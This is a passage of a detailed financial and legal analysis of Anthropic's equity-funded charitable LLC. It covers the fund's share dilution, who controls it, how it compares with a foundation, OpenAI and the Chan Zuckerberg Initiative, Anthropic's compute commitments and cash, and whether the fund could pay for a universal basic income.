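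The 2% additions should be easier for shareholders to accept than the first 5%, because they follow a rise in the company's value. Someone with $10,000 of stock would have $15,000 after a 50% rise, and the Fund's extra shares would then cost them about $300.

### The 20% for the public good

Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its shares as going to the public good, but it did not publish a breakdown of them. The Stochastic Parrot noted that Anthropic also did not say where the shares outside the Fund are held. The published numbers still allow a rough estimate of the breakdown.

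Pollard's estimate of $112 billion for the founders' pledge equals about 1.35 billion shares at the offering price, which is 7.4% of the fully diluted total or 10.2% of existing shares. Since the pledge is for 80%, the seven founders together must own stock worth about $140 billion, or $20 billion each if they hold equal amounts. Fortune described the pledge as 80% of their wealth, not their stock, but the two are probably almost the same for people with $20 billion in one company.

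The pledge appears not to be legally binding, and most of the money will not arrive for some time. The founders sold 23.65 million shares in the offering, slightly more than 1% of their stake, for about $2 billion. According to Bercea, restrictions on selling most of their remaining shares could last until November 2027.

The employees' part is harder to estimate. Anthropic has advertised a one-to-one match on donations of up to 25% of an employee's equity grant. An employee granted 1,000 shares could give 250, Anthropic would add 250, and charities would receive 500. Earlier employees seem to have been offered a three-to-one match, so the same gift would have brought charities 1,000 shares.

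Suppose the employees who take part, about half of the staff, hold half of the 2.85 billion options and restricted stock units, and each gives 25%. Their own gifts would come to about 356 million shares. Two combinations of share count and matching rate then produce a total close to Anthropic's figure:

| Source of shares | Existing shares, one-to-one match | Fully diluted total, three-to-one match |
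|---|---|---|
| The Fund | 5% | 5% |
| Founders' pledge | 10.2% | 7.4% |
| Employees' gifts | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's match | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Total | 20.6% | 20.3% |

The mix is probably in between, because Anthropic has made both offers. The estimate also leaves out shares that employees already own outright. Early employees, who have the most stock, may be more likely to donate.

On these assumptions, founders and employees personally give between just under half and nearly two-thirds of the 20%. Anthropic provides the rest through the Fund and the match, at the expense of all its shareholders. The match has attracted much less attention than the Fund, but it could cost shareholders just as much.

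The three parts of the 20% also affect one another, because new shares for the Fund dilute the stock that founders and employees have already promised to charity, which is about 15% of the company. At the offering price, roughly $12 billion of the Fund's $75 billion would therefore come from money that was already going to charity.

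## Who controls the Fund, and what binds it?

Anthropic owns all of the Fund, so the people who control Anthropic control what the Fund does. The October announcement gave no one outside the company a say in the Fund's spending.

The prospectus settled which shares the Fund gets. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that Anthropic had already put 846.8 million Class N shares into it, about 5% of the company at the time, but the transfer depended on stockholder approval. At the offering price, the shares were worth about $70 billion. They make up only 4.7% of the fully diluted total after the offering, so Anthropic seems to have fixed the number before it sold new shares in November.

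### From a proposal to a payment

Whoever manages the Fund's LLC would have to approve a payment such as $500 million to call-centre workers who have lost their jobs to AI. The Stochastic Parrot noted that the announcement did not explain the Fund's governance. Under Delaware law, the owners of an LLC manage it unless their written agreement appoints someone else. If Anthropic kept to that default, its executives would decide, under the supervision of its board. Anthropic could instead appoint a committee that included outsiders to approve grants.

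The Fund's LLC agreement, the contract that governs an LLC, should say who runs the Fund and for what purpose. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its October prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists their contents, including the company's charter, the agreements behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' voting company, and two office leases, but it doesn't list an agreement for the Fund.

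To raise the $500 million, the Fund could sell about 6 million shares at the offering price, less than 1% of its holding. It would then pay the workers itself or hire another organisation to do so. The Trust and the founders would probably not vote on the payment. Their influence comes from choosing Anthropic's directors, who can set the Fund's policy and decide whether to add the further 2% blocks of shares.

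### Who elects Anthropic's board

According to Zinner, the Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and stockholders elect the other three in a general vote. The founders' voting company, a separate LLC from the Fund, holds 50.1% of that general vote through its single Class F share. It can therefore fill all three seats without any other shareholder's support.

The offering gave the founders more power over the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists the directors as of 7 October. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two seats elected by common shareholders. Yasmin Razavi held a third, which belonged to investors with voting preferred stock. That seat is now among those the founders can fill.

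The Trust had chosen three directors, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless the vote involved a conflict of interest. If the other two directors sided with him, he could have won a vote that all three of the Trust's directors opposed. The Trust therefore needs to fill its seats promptly to keep its majority.

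The Trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and choose their own successors after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Two of the four current trustees have experience relevant to the Fund. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Ben Bernanke is an economist who chaired the Federal Reserve. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

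According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. Employees presumably have this say through their Class E shares, which they lose if they go to work for a rival. They also own a lot of stock, so they would gain if Anthropic gave away less of its equity.

Anthropic justified the founders' power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Their control has no fixed end date, but it lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the voting company for 90 days. Until then, Lichtenberg noted, the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep their control. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are split in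 the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes.

Mowshowitz expected the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders had left, but thought it looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is less of a weakness for the Fund, because checking that a company spends money as it promised is ordinary governance work and doesn't require the trustees to understand how Claude works.

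### Shares that Anthropic holds in itself

Section 160(c) of Delaware's General Corporation Law bars a company from voting its own shares, which its managers could otherwise use to stay in office. Those shares also do not count towards a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. The same rules apply to shares held by another corporation if the company has a majority of the votes in it.

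An LLC is not a corporation, so the part about subsidiaries does not strictly cover the Fund. But Delaware's Court of Chancery read the section broadly in *Speiser v. Baker* (1987). The parent in that case held most of the economic interest in a subsidiary but not a majority of its votes, and the court still found that the subsidiary's shares in the parent "belonged" to the parent. A judge would very probably reach the same result for an LLC that Anthropic owns outright.

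Class N shares have no general vote, but Delaware law gives each class a vote on charter changes that would specifically harm it. Section 160(c) should prevent the Fund from voting its shares on such changes. If the Fund could vote them, Anthropic might have up to a fifth of the votes in a dispute with its largest Class N holders, Amazon and Google, which together hold about 3.7 billion shares by Zinner's percentages.

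Once the Fund sells or gives the shares to an unaffiliated party, they generally become Class A shares with one vote each. Anthropic may still be able to keep control of those votes inside the company. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits, in which charities that own Anthropic stock permanently give their votes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the Fund made its gifts on the same terms, Amodei would gain votes each time it gave stock to a charity. This would make little difference while the founders have 50.1%, but it could matter after the Class F share lapses.

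Accountants also treat the Fund as part of Anthropic, so the company records no expense until the Fund gives money or stock to someone outside.

That gives managers a reason to put off giving. At the offering price, giving away a tenth of the Fund's shares would add about $7 billion in expenses. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%. At that rate, adjusted operating profit would be about $7.4 billion a year. Companies often leave unusual charges out of adjusted figures, but a gift of that size would still make the official results look much worse, even if it used no cash.

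If Anthropic went bankrupt, creditors could claim its ownership of the LLC, and with it any cash the Fund had set aside for grants. Money that Anthropic had already given to an independent charity would usually be safe.

### An LLC instead of a charity

Anthropic wrote that it chose an LLC over a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, to allow "adjustability between different forms of giving". The obvious alternative was a private foundation, the kind of 501(c)(3) that a single donor usually funds. The main differences are:

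| | Private foundation | LLC owned by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Required payout | About 5% of investment assets a year | None |
| Deals with insiders | Mostly banned, even at a fair price | Allowed, subject to directors' duties and disclosure rules |
| Tax deduction | When Anthropic gives to the foundation, up to a yearly limit | When the LLC gives to a charity, up to the same limit |
| Public reporting | A yearly return that lists grants, assets and managers' pay | None of its own, though Anthropic reports as a listed company |
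| Politics | No support for candidates, and a heavy tax on most lobbying | Allowed, apart from Anthropic's promise |
| Reversing course | Assets must stay in charitable use | The owner can change the purpose or close the LLC |

The payout rule would make the largest practical difference. A foundation with $70 billion of investments would have to spend about $3.5 billion a year, while the Fund could hold its shares for decades without making a grant.

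The rule on insiders would bar a foundation funded by Anthropic from buying Claude subscriptions from the company, even at a discount. The Fund could spend money on Claude, which would return part of its wealth to its owner as sales revenue.

Anthropic loses few tax benefits by using an LLC. A US company can deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income each year, so even with $7 billion of taxable income, Anthropic could deduct no more than $700 million. Anthropic also owes no tax when it sells its own stock, and tax law by default treats an LLC with one owner as part of that owner, so the Fund should be able to sell its Anthropic shares tax-free. The choice matters much more to a rich individual. Ray Madoff, a professor at Boston College Law School, estimated that Elon Musk could save about $7 billion in tax by giving away $10 billion of SpaceX stock through a charitable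 vehicle, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026).

The LLC form may not add much flexibility for the most likely kind of direct distribution, because charities can already give cash to people who are poor or in distress. GiveDirectly, a US charity, has done so for years. A charity could help a laid-off call-centre worker who was struggling to pay rent, but it would have trouble paying every former call-centre worker regardless of wealth, or every resident of a state. The LLC form therefore matters more the closer the Fund's payments come to a UBI.

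US tax law provides another good reason for an LLC, though Anthropic did not mention it. If a private foundation and people closely connected to it together hold more than 20% of a company's votes, the foundation can normally keep only about 2% of the company. The founders' voting power would probably put the combined votes above 20%, so a foundation would have to dispose of more than half of a 5% stake, normally within five years. A plan to hold a stake that increases as the company grows would not work under those rules.

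### The promise to stay out of politics

Anthropic has promised not to use the Fund's equity for lobbying or political giving. The sensible reading is that this also covers cash from selling the equity, since campaigns and lobbyists rarely take payment in stock. However, someone could read the promise narrowly and argue that it no longer applies once the shares are sold for cash.

The promise does not limit what Anthropic spends from its own accounts. In February 2026, the company announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. If the Fund pays for a project that Anthropic would otherwise have funded, such as research on AI and jobs, the company has more money left for politics, and nobody could trace that money to the Fund.

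Grants to nonprofits are harder to judge because many US charities do some lobbying, which the law allows within limits. If the Fund gives a food bank $10 million for general expenses and the food bank lobbies for larger food benefits, it is unclear whether Anthropic's equity has paid for lobbying. Foundations can support such a charity as long as they do not earmark the money for lobbying. That rule is workable, and Anthropic could adopt it.

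### Who could enforce the commitment?

State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue those that misuse their assets. They have no comparable authority over an LLC owned by a for-profit company. Enforcement is therefore left to people with some other legal claim on Anthropic, most of whom have no right or no reason to sue.

Workers and charities that hope for money from the Fund have no right to it. Anthropic's directors must consider the people its conduct affects, but under Delaware law those people cannot enforce that duty in court. A charity could sue for breach of contract if it had a signed grant agreement.

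Shareholders with enough stock can sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit. But an unspent Fund costs them nothing, and if Anthropic cancelled it they would own slightly more of the company. They are therefore more likely to sue because the Fund gives away too much than because it gives away too little. They might claim that the company misled them, but investors in such cases usually have to show that they lost money, and breaking a promise to give away 5% of the company would probably raise the share price.

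The Trust has a better chance of holding Anthropic to its word, because it can replace the directors it elected. Its trustees have no financial stake, so they would not profit from cancelling the Fund. But according to the Harvard Law School Forum article, the founders designed this structure for a different problem, which is that AI may become immensely powerful before laws and norms restrain the companies building it. A trustee may hesitate to remove a good director because the Fund was slow to make grants one year.

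### The OpenAI Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative

OpenAI has the reverse arrangement, in which a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI began as this nonprofit, which received about 26% of the for-profit business in a restructuring completed in October 2025. The stake was then worth about $130 billion. Share sales since then have presumably diluted that percentage. The foundation announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI.

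Under the 2025 terms, the OpenAI Foundation also has a contractual right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which may never happen. Anthropic's Fund could get its first extra shares after a rise of 50%, but only if the board chooses to grant them.

Because the OpenAI Foundation is a 501(c)(3), it must use its stake in the company for charitable purposes. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring, and they can go to court if the Foundation breaks them. But the Foundation's independence from the company is limited. At the time of the restructuring, almost the same people sat on both boards, so the directors who were meant to supervise the company for the charity were largely supervising themselves.

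The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative is closer to the Fund in form. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), and Priscilla Chan set it up as an LLC in December 2015 and promised it 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, over their lifetimes. Facebook told investors that Zuckerberg would keep control of how the shares were voted and planned to sell or give away no more than $1 billion of stock in each of the next three years.

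Critics at the time pointed out that nothing obliged the LLC to give money away, and critics now make a similar point about Anthropic. The Initiative has still given away billions of dollars since then, partly through a separate charitable foundation.

Chan and Zuckerberg also used their freedom to change direction. The Initiative spent years funding education and advocacy on immigration and criminal justice, then withdrew from much of that work. In November 2025, the couple made biomedical research their main focus, through a network of institutes called Biohub. Some groups that had relied on the money had to look for other donors. A foundation can also change its priorities, so the LLC form was not the whole cause. People who depend on regular payments from a donor face this risk under either form.

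The comparison with Anthropic is limited because Chan and Zuckerberg were giving away their own wealth. No other shareholder stood to gain if they stopped, whereas every Anthropic shareholder would stand to gain if the company stopped giving.

### Is Anthropic giving to itself?

Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace that the Fund would not be required to do anything and that Anthropic could take all the money back. Judging by the documents published in October, he was right on both points. Anthropic would be moving shares from one part of its business to another, and the public would own nothing until the Fund paid somebody.

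If Anthropic took the shares back, the benefit would go to the other shareholders, who would avoid dilution of nearly 5%. Anthropic would not gain $70 billion to spend. Recovering old shares adds little, because a company can create new ones whenever its charter and the stock exchange's rules allow.

The founders would not gain much from cancelling the Fund, relative to their wealth. They have about 240 million shares each, Lichtenberg reported, which together make up nearly 10% of the fully diluted company without the Fund. Cancelling it would therefore add nearly $7 billion to the combined value of their stock at the offering price. If they kept their pledge to give away 80%, each would keep about $200 million of that gain, on top of the roughly $20 billion of stock each already owns. They would be more likely to cancel the Fund to help the company, for example to use the shares for hiring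 or to reassure investors, than to enrich themselves.

Anthropic's defence is that nobody knows how AI will affect work, so a fund with fixed purposes could end up solving the wrong problem. This is a good argument for a broad purpose, but not for letting Anthropic take the shares back. The company could promise never to reclaim them and still leave open whether the money goes to retraining, cash payments or medical research.

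The Trust adds some protection, because people with no money at stake choose most of the board, but it is uncertain how long that protection would last in a serious conflict. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, an independent board remained to guard the company's social mission. Fortune reported that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after a boycott in July 2021. Unilever later fired the Ben & Jerry's chief executive over political disputes, and eventually spun off its ice cream business so that the independent board could no longer impose costs on Unilever.

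Anthropic's Trust is in a stronger position than Ben & Jerry's board was, because the Trust elects directors of the parent company. But the Fund is a subsidiary, as Ben & Jerry's was, and a committee with power only over the Fund would be as vulnerable to the parent company as that board was.

Anthropic could fix most of this without turning the Fund into a charity. Delaware lets an LLC's owner write almost any terms into the LLC's agreement, and those terms can give enforceable rights to people who are not owners. Anthropic could set a minimum yearly payout, publish every grant, and require the Trust's consent before anyone returned shares to the company or changed the ban on political spending. The agreement would also have to stop Anthropic from amending those terms by itself, since a sole owner can otherwise remove the restrictions it wrote.

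## Does the Fund depend on AI companies becoming profitable?

Laidlaw argued in The Blaze that the Fund will fail unless Anthropic's finances improve. According to Laidlaw, Anthropic is "bleeding cash", and if that continues, investors will stop supplying the money the Fund depends on. Laidlaw also argued more broadly that "free money for all" requires AI companies to be financially sustainable, and that so far they are not.

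When Laidlaw wrote on 30 October, Anthropic's prospectus covered results only through June. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Neither loss measures cash, though both seem to support Laidlaw.

### Is Anthropic losing cash?

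An operating loss comes from running the business, while a net loss also includes financing, tax and accounting charges. Anthropic has had both operating profits and operating losses during 2026. The table uses figures from Anthropic's filings and some that *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from them. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

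| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | about 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating profit or loss | $1.7 billion loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the third-quarter loss. It rented $5.0 billion of computing capacity at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. It also recorded $2.0 billion of expenses for the stock it uses to match employees' donations. Without the donation expense, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

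*Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) wrongly gives the operating loss as $536 million. It also describes the $5.0 billion total cost of the short-term capacity as a charge for buying hardware at a premium, though the premium is only part of that cost.

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out charitable expenses and employees' stock pay. Deutscher reported that it rose by $300 million to $2.5 billion in the third quarter. That was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The 15% was higher than the 11% that news reports had given before the filing. The adjusted figure slightly overstates the company's profitability, because employees would want more cash if they received no stock.

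The third-quarter net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because of Anthropic's convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into 100 million shares. At $10 a share, the shares are worth what the investor lent. If the price rises to $30, the company owes shares worth $3 billion, and a company that reports its notes at their current value records the extra $2 billion as a loss.

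The company pays out no cash when this happens. The other shareholders bear a cost, since the investor gets shares for a third of their current price, and the company recorded that cost as a loss because its share price had risen. The same rise makes the Fund's shares more valuable, so this part of the net loss is no reason to expect the Fund to run out of money.

Mowshowitz gave the same explanation for the $80 billion loss in the first half. Zinner reported that Amazon's notes turned into shares when Anthropic went public, so losses of this kind should largely disappear. The fourth-quarter results may include one last large charge for the period before the offering.

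Mowshowitz concluded that "Anthropic is profitable", with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $693 million in the same months. Both can be true because paying employees in stock is an expense that uses no cash, and customers may pay in advance while some bills are not yet due. The $3.9 billion can't include money from investors, because Google and Amazon alone bought about $15 billion of Anthropic's shares under agreements signed in March and April. It must come from the business, probably before subtracting purchases of equipment.

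Anthropic has also kept most of what investors gave it. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that, excluding banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves at the end of June.

Laidlaw was therefore wrong to say that Anthropic was bleeding cash, at least in the period its published results covered. Mowshowitz was too generous in calling it "profitable", since it made an operating profit in only one of the year's first three quarters. The third quarter's cash flow is harder to judge. Nolan reported that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, but that figure includes an unused credit line, so it doesn't show that the company's cash had grown since June.

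### Did investors stop paying?

Three weeks after Laidlaw's article, Anthropic completed the largest IPO on record. It had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $64 billion. Investors wanted to buy more than that, so Anthropic and its banks offered 980 million shares at $83 each. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) describes that price as "well above" the planned range. Including the private sale to seven companies and the banks' extra shares, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

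Some of this money is weaker evidence of investors' confidence in Anthropic than it appears. Google and the chipmaker AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of what they paid, Zinner noted, and Anthropic can now ask them for $12.5 billion less in future. Five of the seven private buyers also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so part of their investment will come back to them as sales. But the private sale raised only $26 billion, and most of the money came from the public offering, whose buyers had seen the third-quarter loss.

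Investment could still stop later. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google has promised another $10 billion on request, but that some of this financing depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. If Anthropic misses them, Google can defer payment. Anthropic might then lose access to the money when falling sales make it most useful, much as Laidlaw predicted.

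### The bills still to come

Anthropic's future spending commitments are more concerning than its past losses. At the start of November, it disclosed about $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The payments are spread over almost two decades, but a large part is due before 2031.

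| Period | Total due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The $117 billion from the share sales would cover the first year's bills and leave $46 billion. From late 2027, however, the bills will average as much per year as Anthropic kept from its IPO, which was the largest in history.

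Anthropic must spend at least $276 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. It can end these contracts, its biggest, only if the supplier seriously breaks them. About $214 billion of the $895 billion is less binding, because it depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or comes with a right to cancel. Either side can also end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. At full capacity, those agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month. Cancelling them would save Anthropic a lot of money, but if SpaceXAI cancelled, Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve its customers.

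Anthropic's customers have made far fewer commitments to it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Many can use less or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than two months' sales at the third-quarter rate.

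Sales growth has also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Growth of 47% in three months is still very fast, but Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that, for the first time on record, Anthropic added less revenue than in the previous quarter ($5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion). Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced the third-quarter increase by about $600 million, and Nolan thought they might reflect competition. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who had violated its usage policy. It could lose much of that revenue if it enforced the policy more strictly.

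Whether Anthropic can pay depends mostly on how fast its revenue grows. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that revenue for the four quarters after September would total $193.6 billion if it keeps growing by 47% a quarter. It would total $81.7 billion if the growth rate keeps falling by about two-thirds each quarter, as it did in the third quarter. Anthropic's cash costs other than computing seem to be about $18 billion a year, based on its third-quarter expenses excluding stock pay and donated shares. In the slower case, Anthropic would fall about $7 billion short over the year, which it could easily afford.

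A longer stall would be much more serious. Suppose revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year until the end of 2030:

- Anthropic would receive about $288 billion from customers.
- It would owe $452 billion under its existing commitments and spend about $78 billion on other costs.
- The shortfall would be about $242 billion.
- Its cash at the end of June plus the proceeds of the share sales come to about $248 billion.

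Anthropic could therefore survive more than four years without any growth, but would have almost no money left by then. This rough calculation leaves out interest, taxes, new borrowing and any contracts that Anthropic cancels. If revenue fell, the money would run out sooner.

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic bases its commitments on a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. This rule is sensible if Anthropic's forecasts are good, but most of the commitments are newer than his remark. Deutscher reported that Anthropic's purchase commitments, excluding some leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to roughly $314 billion by the third quarter. The prospectus is less reassuring than Amodei's remark, stating that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

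### What the Fund needs

The Fund does not rely on Anthropic's profits for income. Anthropic has no plans to pay dividends in the near term, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026). Even if Anthropic made a $50 billion profit next year, the Fund would probably receive no cash.

The Fund can raise money by selling its shares to investors, or it can give shares to charities, which can sell them. Either way, the cash comes from the buyers, so the Fund could pay for large programmes even if Anthropic lost money for years, as long as investors wanted the stock.

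Anthropic's share price depends mainly on the profits investors expect in future. The third-quarter operating loss was about 3 cents a share, compared with an offering price of $83. Between 20 November and 4 December, the rise in the share price added about $26 billion to the value of the Fund's 846.8 million shares, although Anthropic published no new quarterly results in that time.

Investors are already counting on very large profits. If a mature company sells for 25 times its yearly profit, a value of $1.5 trillion requires a profit of $60 billion a year. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit is running at about $10 billion a year, before tax. For investors to earn 10% a year without dividends, Anthropic would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion in five years, which at the same multiple would require a yearly profit of about $97 billion. At a 30% profit margin, which would be very good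 for a company of that size, it would need about $320 billion in annual sales, nearly five times the third-quarter rate. Williams likewise thought Anthropic's revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions a year to recoup its spending on computing.

The Fund could therefore lose most of its value long before Anthropic ran out of money. In the example in which revenue stops growing, Anthropic can pay its bills until the end of 2030. But a company that makes $10 billion a year in profit and isn't growing might be worth about 25 times that, or $250 billion, not counting its cash. That is about $14 a share, which would make the Fund's stake worth $12 billion instead of $70 billion.

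A smaller fall would also matter. The table shows what happens if the price halves from the offering price or from its level on 4 December. The third column assumes a draw rate of 4%, meaning the Fund spends 4% of its current value each year. The last column assumes the Fund has promised a fixed $2.8 billion a year.

| Share price | Value of the Fund | Yearly spending at 4% | Shares sold each year to raise $2.8 billion |
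|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $102 billion | $4.1 billion | 23 million |
| $83 | $70 billion | $2.8 billion | 34 million |
| $60 (half of $120) | $51 billion | $2.0 billion | 47 million |
| $41.50 (half of $83) | $35 billion | $1.4 billion | 67 million |

With a 4% draw rate, halving the share price halves what the Fund can spend, and the people it pays bear the loss immediately. If the Fund has promised fixed payments, it must instead sell twice as many shares to make them. Its original holding would last about 25 years at $83 a share, but only 12 to 13 years at $41.50. If the price later recovered, the Fund would not regain the shares it had sold at the lower price.

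A fall in the stock price would also delay additions to the Fund. If the baseline were the offering price, for example, a stock that had fallen to $41.50 would have to triple before the board could add shares.

Falls of this size can happen to profitable companies too. Facebook made a profit of $1 billion in the year before its IPO in May 2012, but its shares lost more than half their value in less than four months, from $38 to below $18. They took about a year to return to the offering price. Becoming profitable would not protect the Fund from a similar fall if investors had expected larger profits.

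### How OpenAI compares

Laidlaw's description of AI companies fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, although its revenue rose by about 50%. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and noted that the loss excluded another $2.6 billion in stock pay.

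On these adjusted figures, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of sales, while Anthropic made about 15 cents. The two companies may adjust their results somewhat differently, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. OpenAI's loss was down from $1.50 per dollar of sales in the second quarter, but the company "remains far off from profitability", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

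Even so, the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, so a charitable fund can own very valuable shares in a company that is losing a lot of money. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI probably can't go on for long without new money from investors. If they refused, Anthropic could gain some of OpenAI's customers, but its Fund's shares might still lose value, because investors who had just lost money on one AI company would probably pay less for shares in another.

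### What is left of The Blaze's argument

Laidlaw was wrong about Anthropic's cash and, so far, about its investors, but right that the Fund can't keep its value if Anthropic never earns the large profits investors expect. The Fund doesn't need those profits now, but it needs investors to keep expecting them until it has sold its shares.

The Fund could make itself safer by steadily selling its Anthropic stock and putting the money into other investments. If it sold a tenth of its original holding each year, it would have sold half after five years. A later crash would then hurt the buyers of those shares more than the people the Fund was meant to help. The Fund's new investments would still be at risk if Anthropic went bankrupt.

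Anthropic would also have a reason to delay those sales if it needed to raise money by selling new shares. The Fund would be competing with it for buyers, and large sales by both could push the price down. Because Anthropic controls when the Fund sells, the company's finances could affect the Fund even while its shares were still valuable.

Laidlaw's article also leaves open how AI could take everyone's job while AI companies fail to make money. If AI companies fail because their products can't do much useful work, fewer people will lose their jobs and need the Fund's help. But AI could also become very good while competition made it so cheap that most of the gains went to the businesses using it. Many workers could then lose their jobs while Anthropic's shares fell. The Fund would be least able to help in that case, because its money is in an AI company rather than in the businesses that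 save on wages.

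## Could the Fund pay for a universal basic income?

The Fund is far too small to pay for a national UBI. Laidlaw thought it could lead to one if Anthropic's finances improved, but even at the high share price of early December, the Fund could cover only about 0.14% of the cost.

A common proposal is to pay every adult $1,000 a month. The US Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* put the number of adults at 269.8 million in July 2025. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, roughly a tenth of what the US economy produces.

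At the share price on 4 December, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $109 billion. Rounding up to $110 billion gives these results:

- With a draw rate of 4%, the Fund could spend $4.4 billion a year.
- Shared among all US residents, that is $13 each per year. Shared among adults only, it is $16.
- If the Fund sold everything and shared out the money once, each resident would get about $320.
- To pay the full UBI at a 4% draw rate, the Fund would need about $81 trillion, more than 700 times what it has.

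A well-invested fund can usually last for decades at a 4% draw rate. Spending faster would not help much, because the Fund's entire $110 billion would cover the UBI for only 12 days.

The one-time payment of $320 is optimistic, because the Fund could not sell its whole stake at once without pushing down the price.

A critic of basic income quoted by Semafor estimated that paying "every American" $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. That amount would cover only 308 million people. Paying everyone the full rate, including children, would cost $4.1 trillion.

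### Larger funds and smaller payments

The table shows how much more a larger fund could pay. The second row uses all the stock that Anthropic describes as going to the public good, at the price on 4 December. The third assumes that seven companies with large AI businesses each put 5% of their shares into a similar fund. The last two assume that Anthropic grows from a baseline of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and that its board adds shares at every opportunity. Each of these two rows uses a different reading of the formula.

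| Shares available | Value | Yearly spending at 4% | Per US adult | Share of UBI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Fund in December 2026 | $110 billion | $4.4 billion | $16 | 0.14% |
| 20% of Anthropic | $436 billion | $17 billion | $65 | 0.5% |
| 5% of seven companies | $913 billion | $37 billion | $135 | 1.1% |
| The Fund at $10 trillion, compound steps | $1.5 trillion | $60 billion | $222 | 1.9% |
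| The Fund at $10 trillion, fixed steps | $4.1 trillion | $164 billion | $608 | 5.1% |

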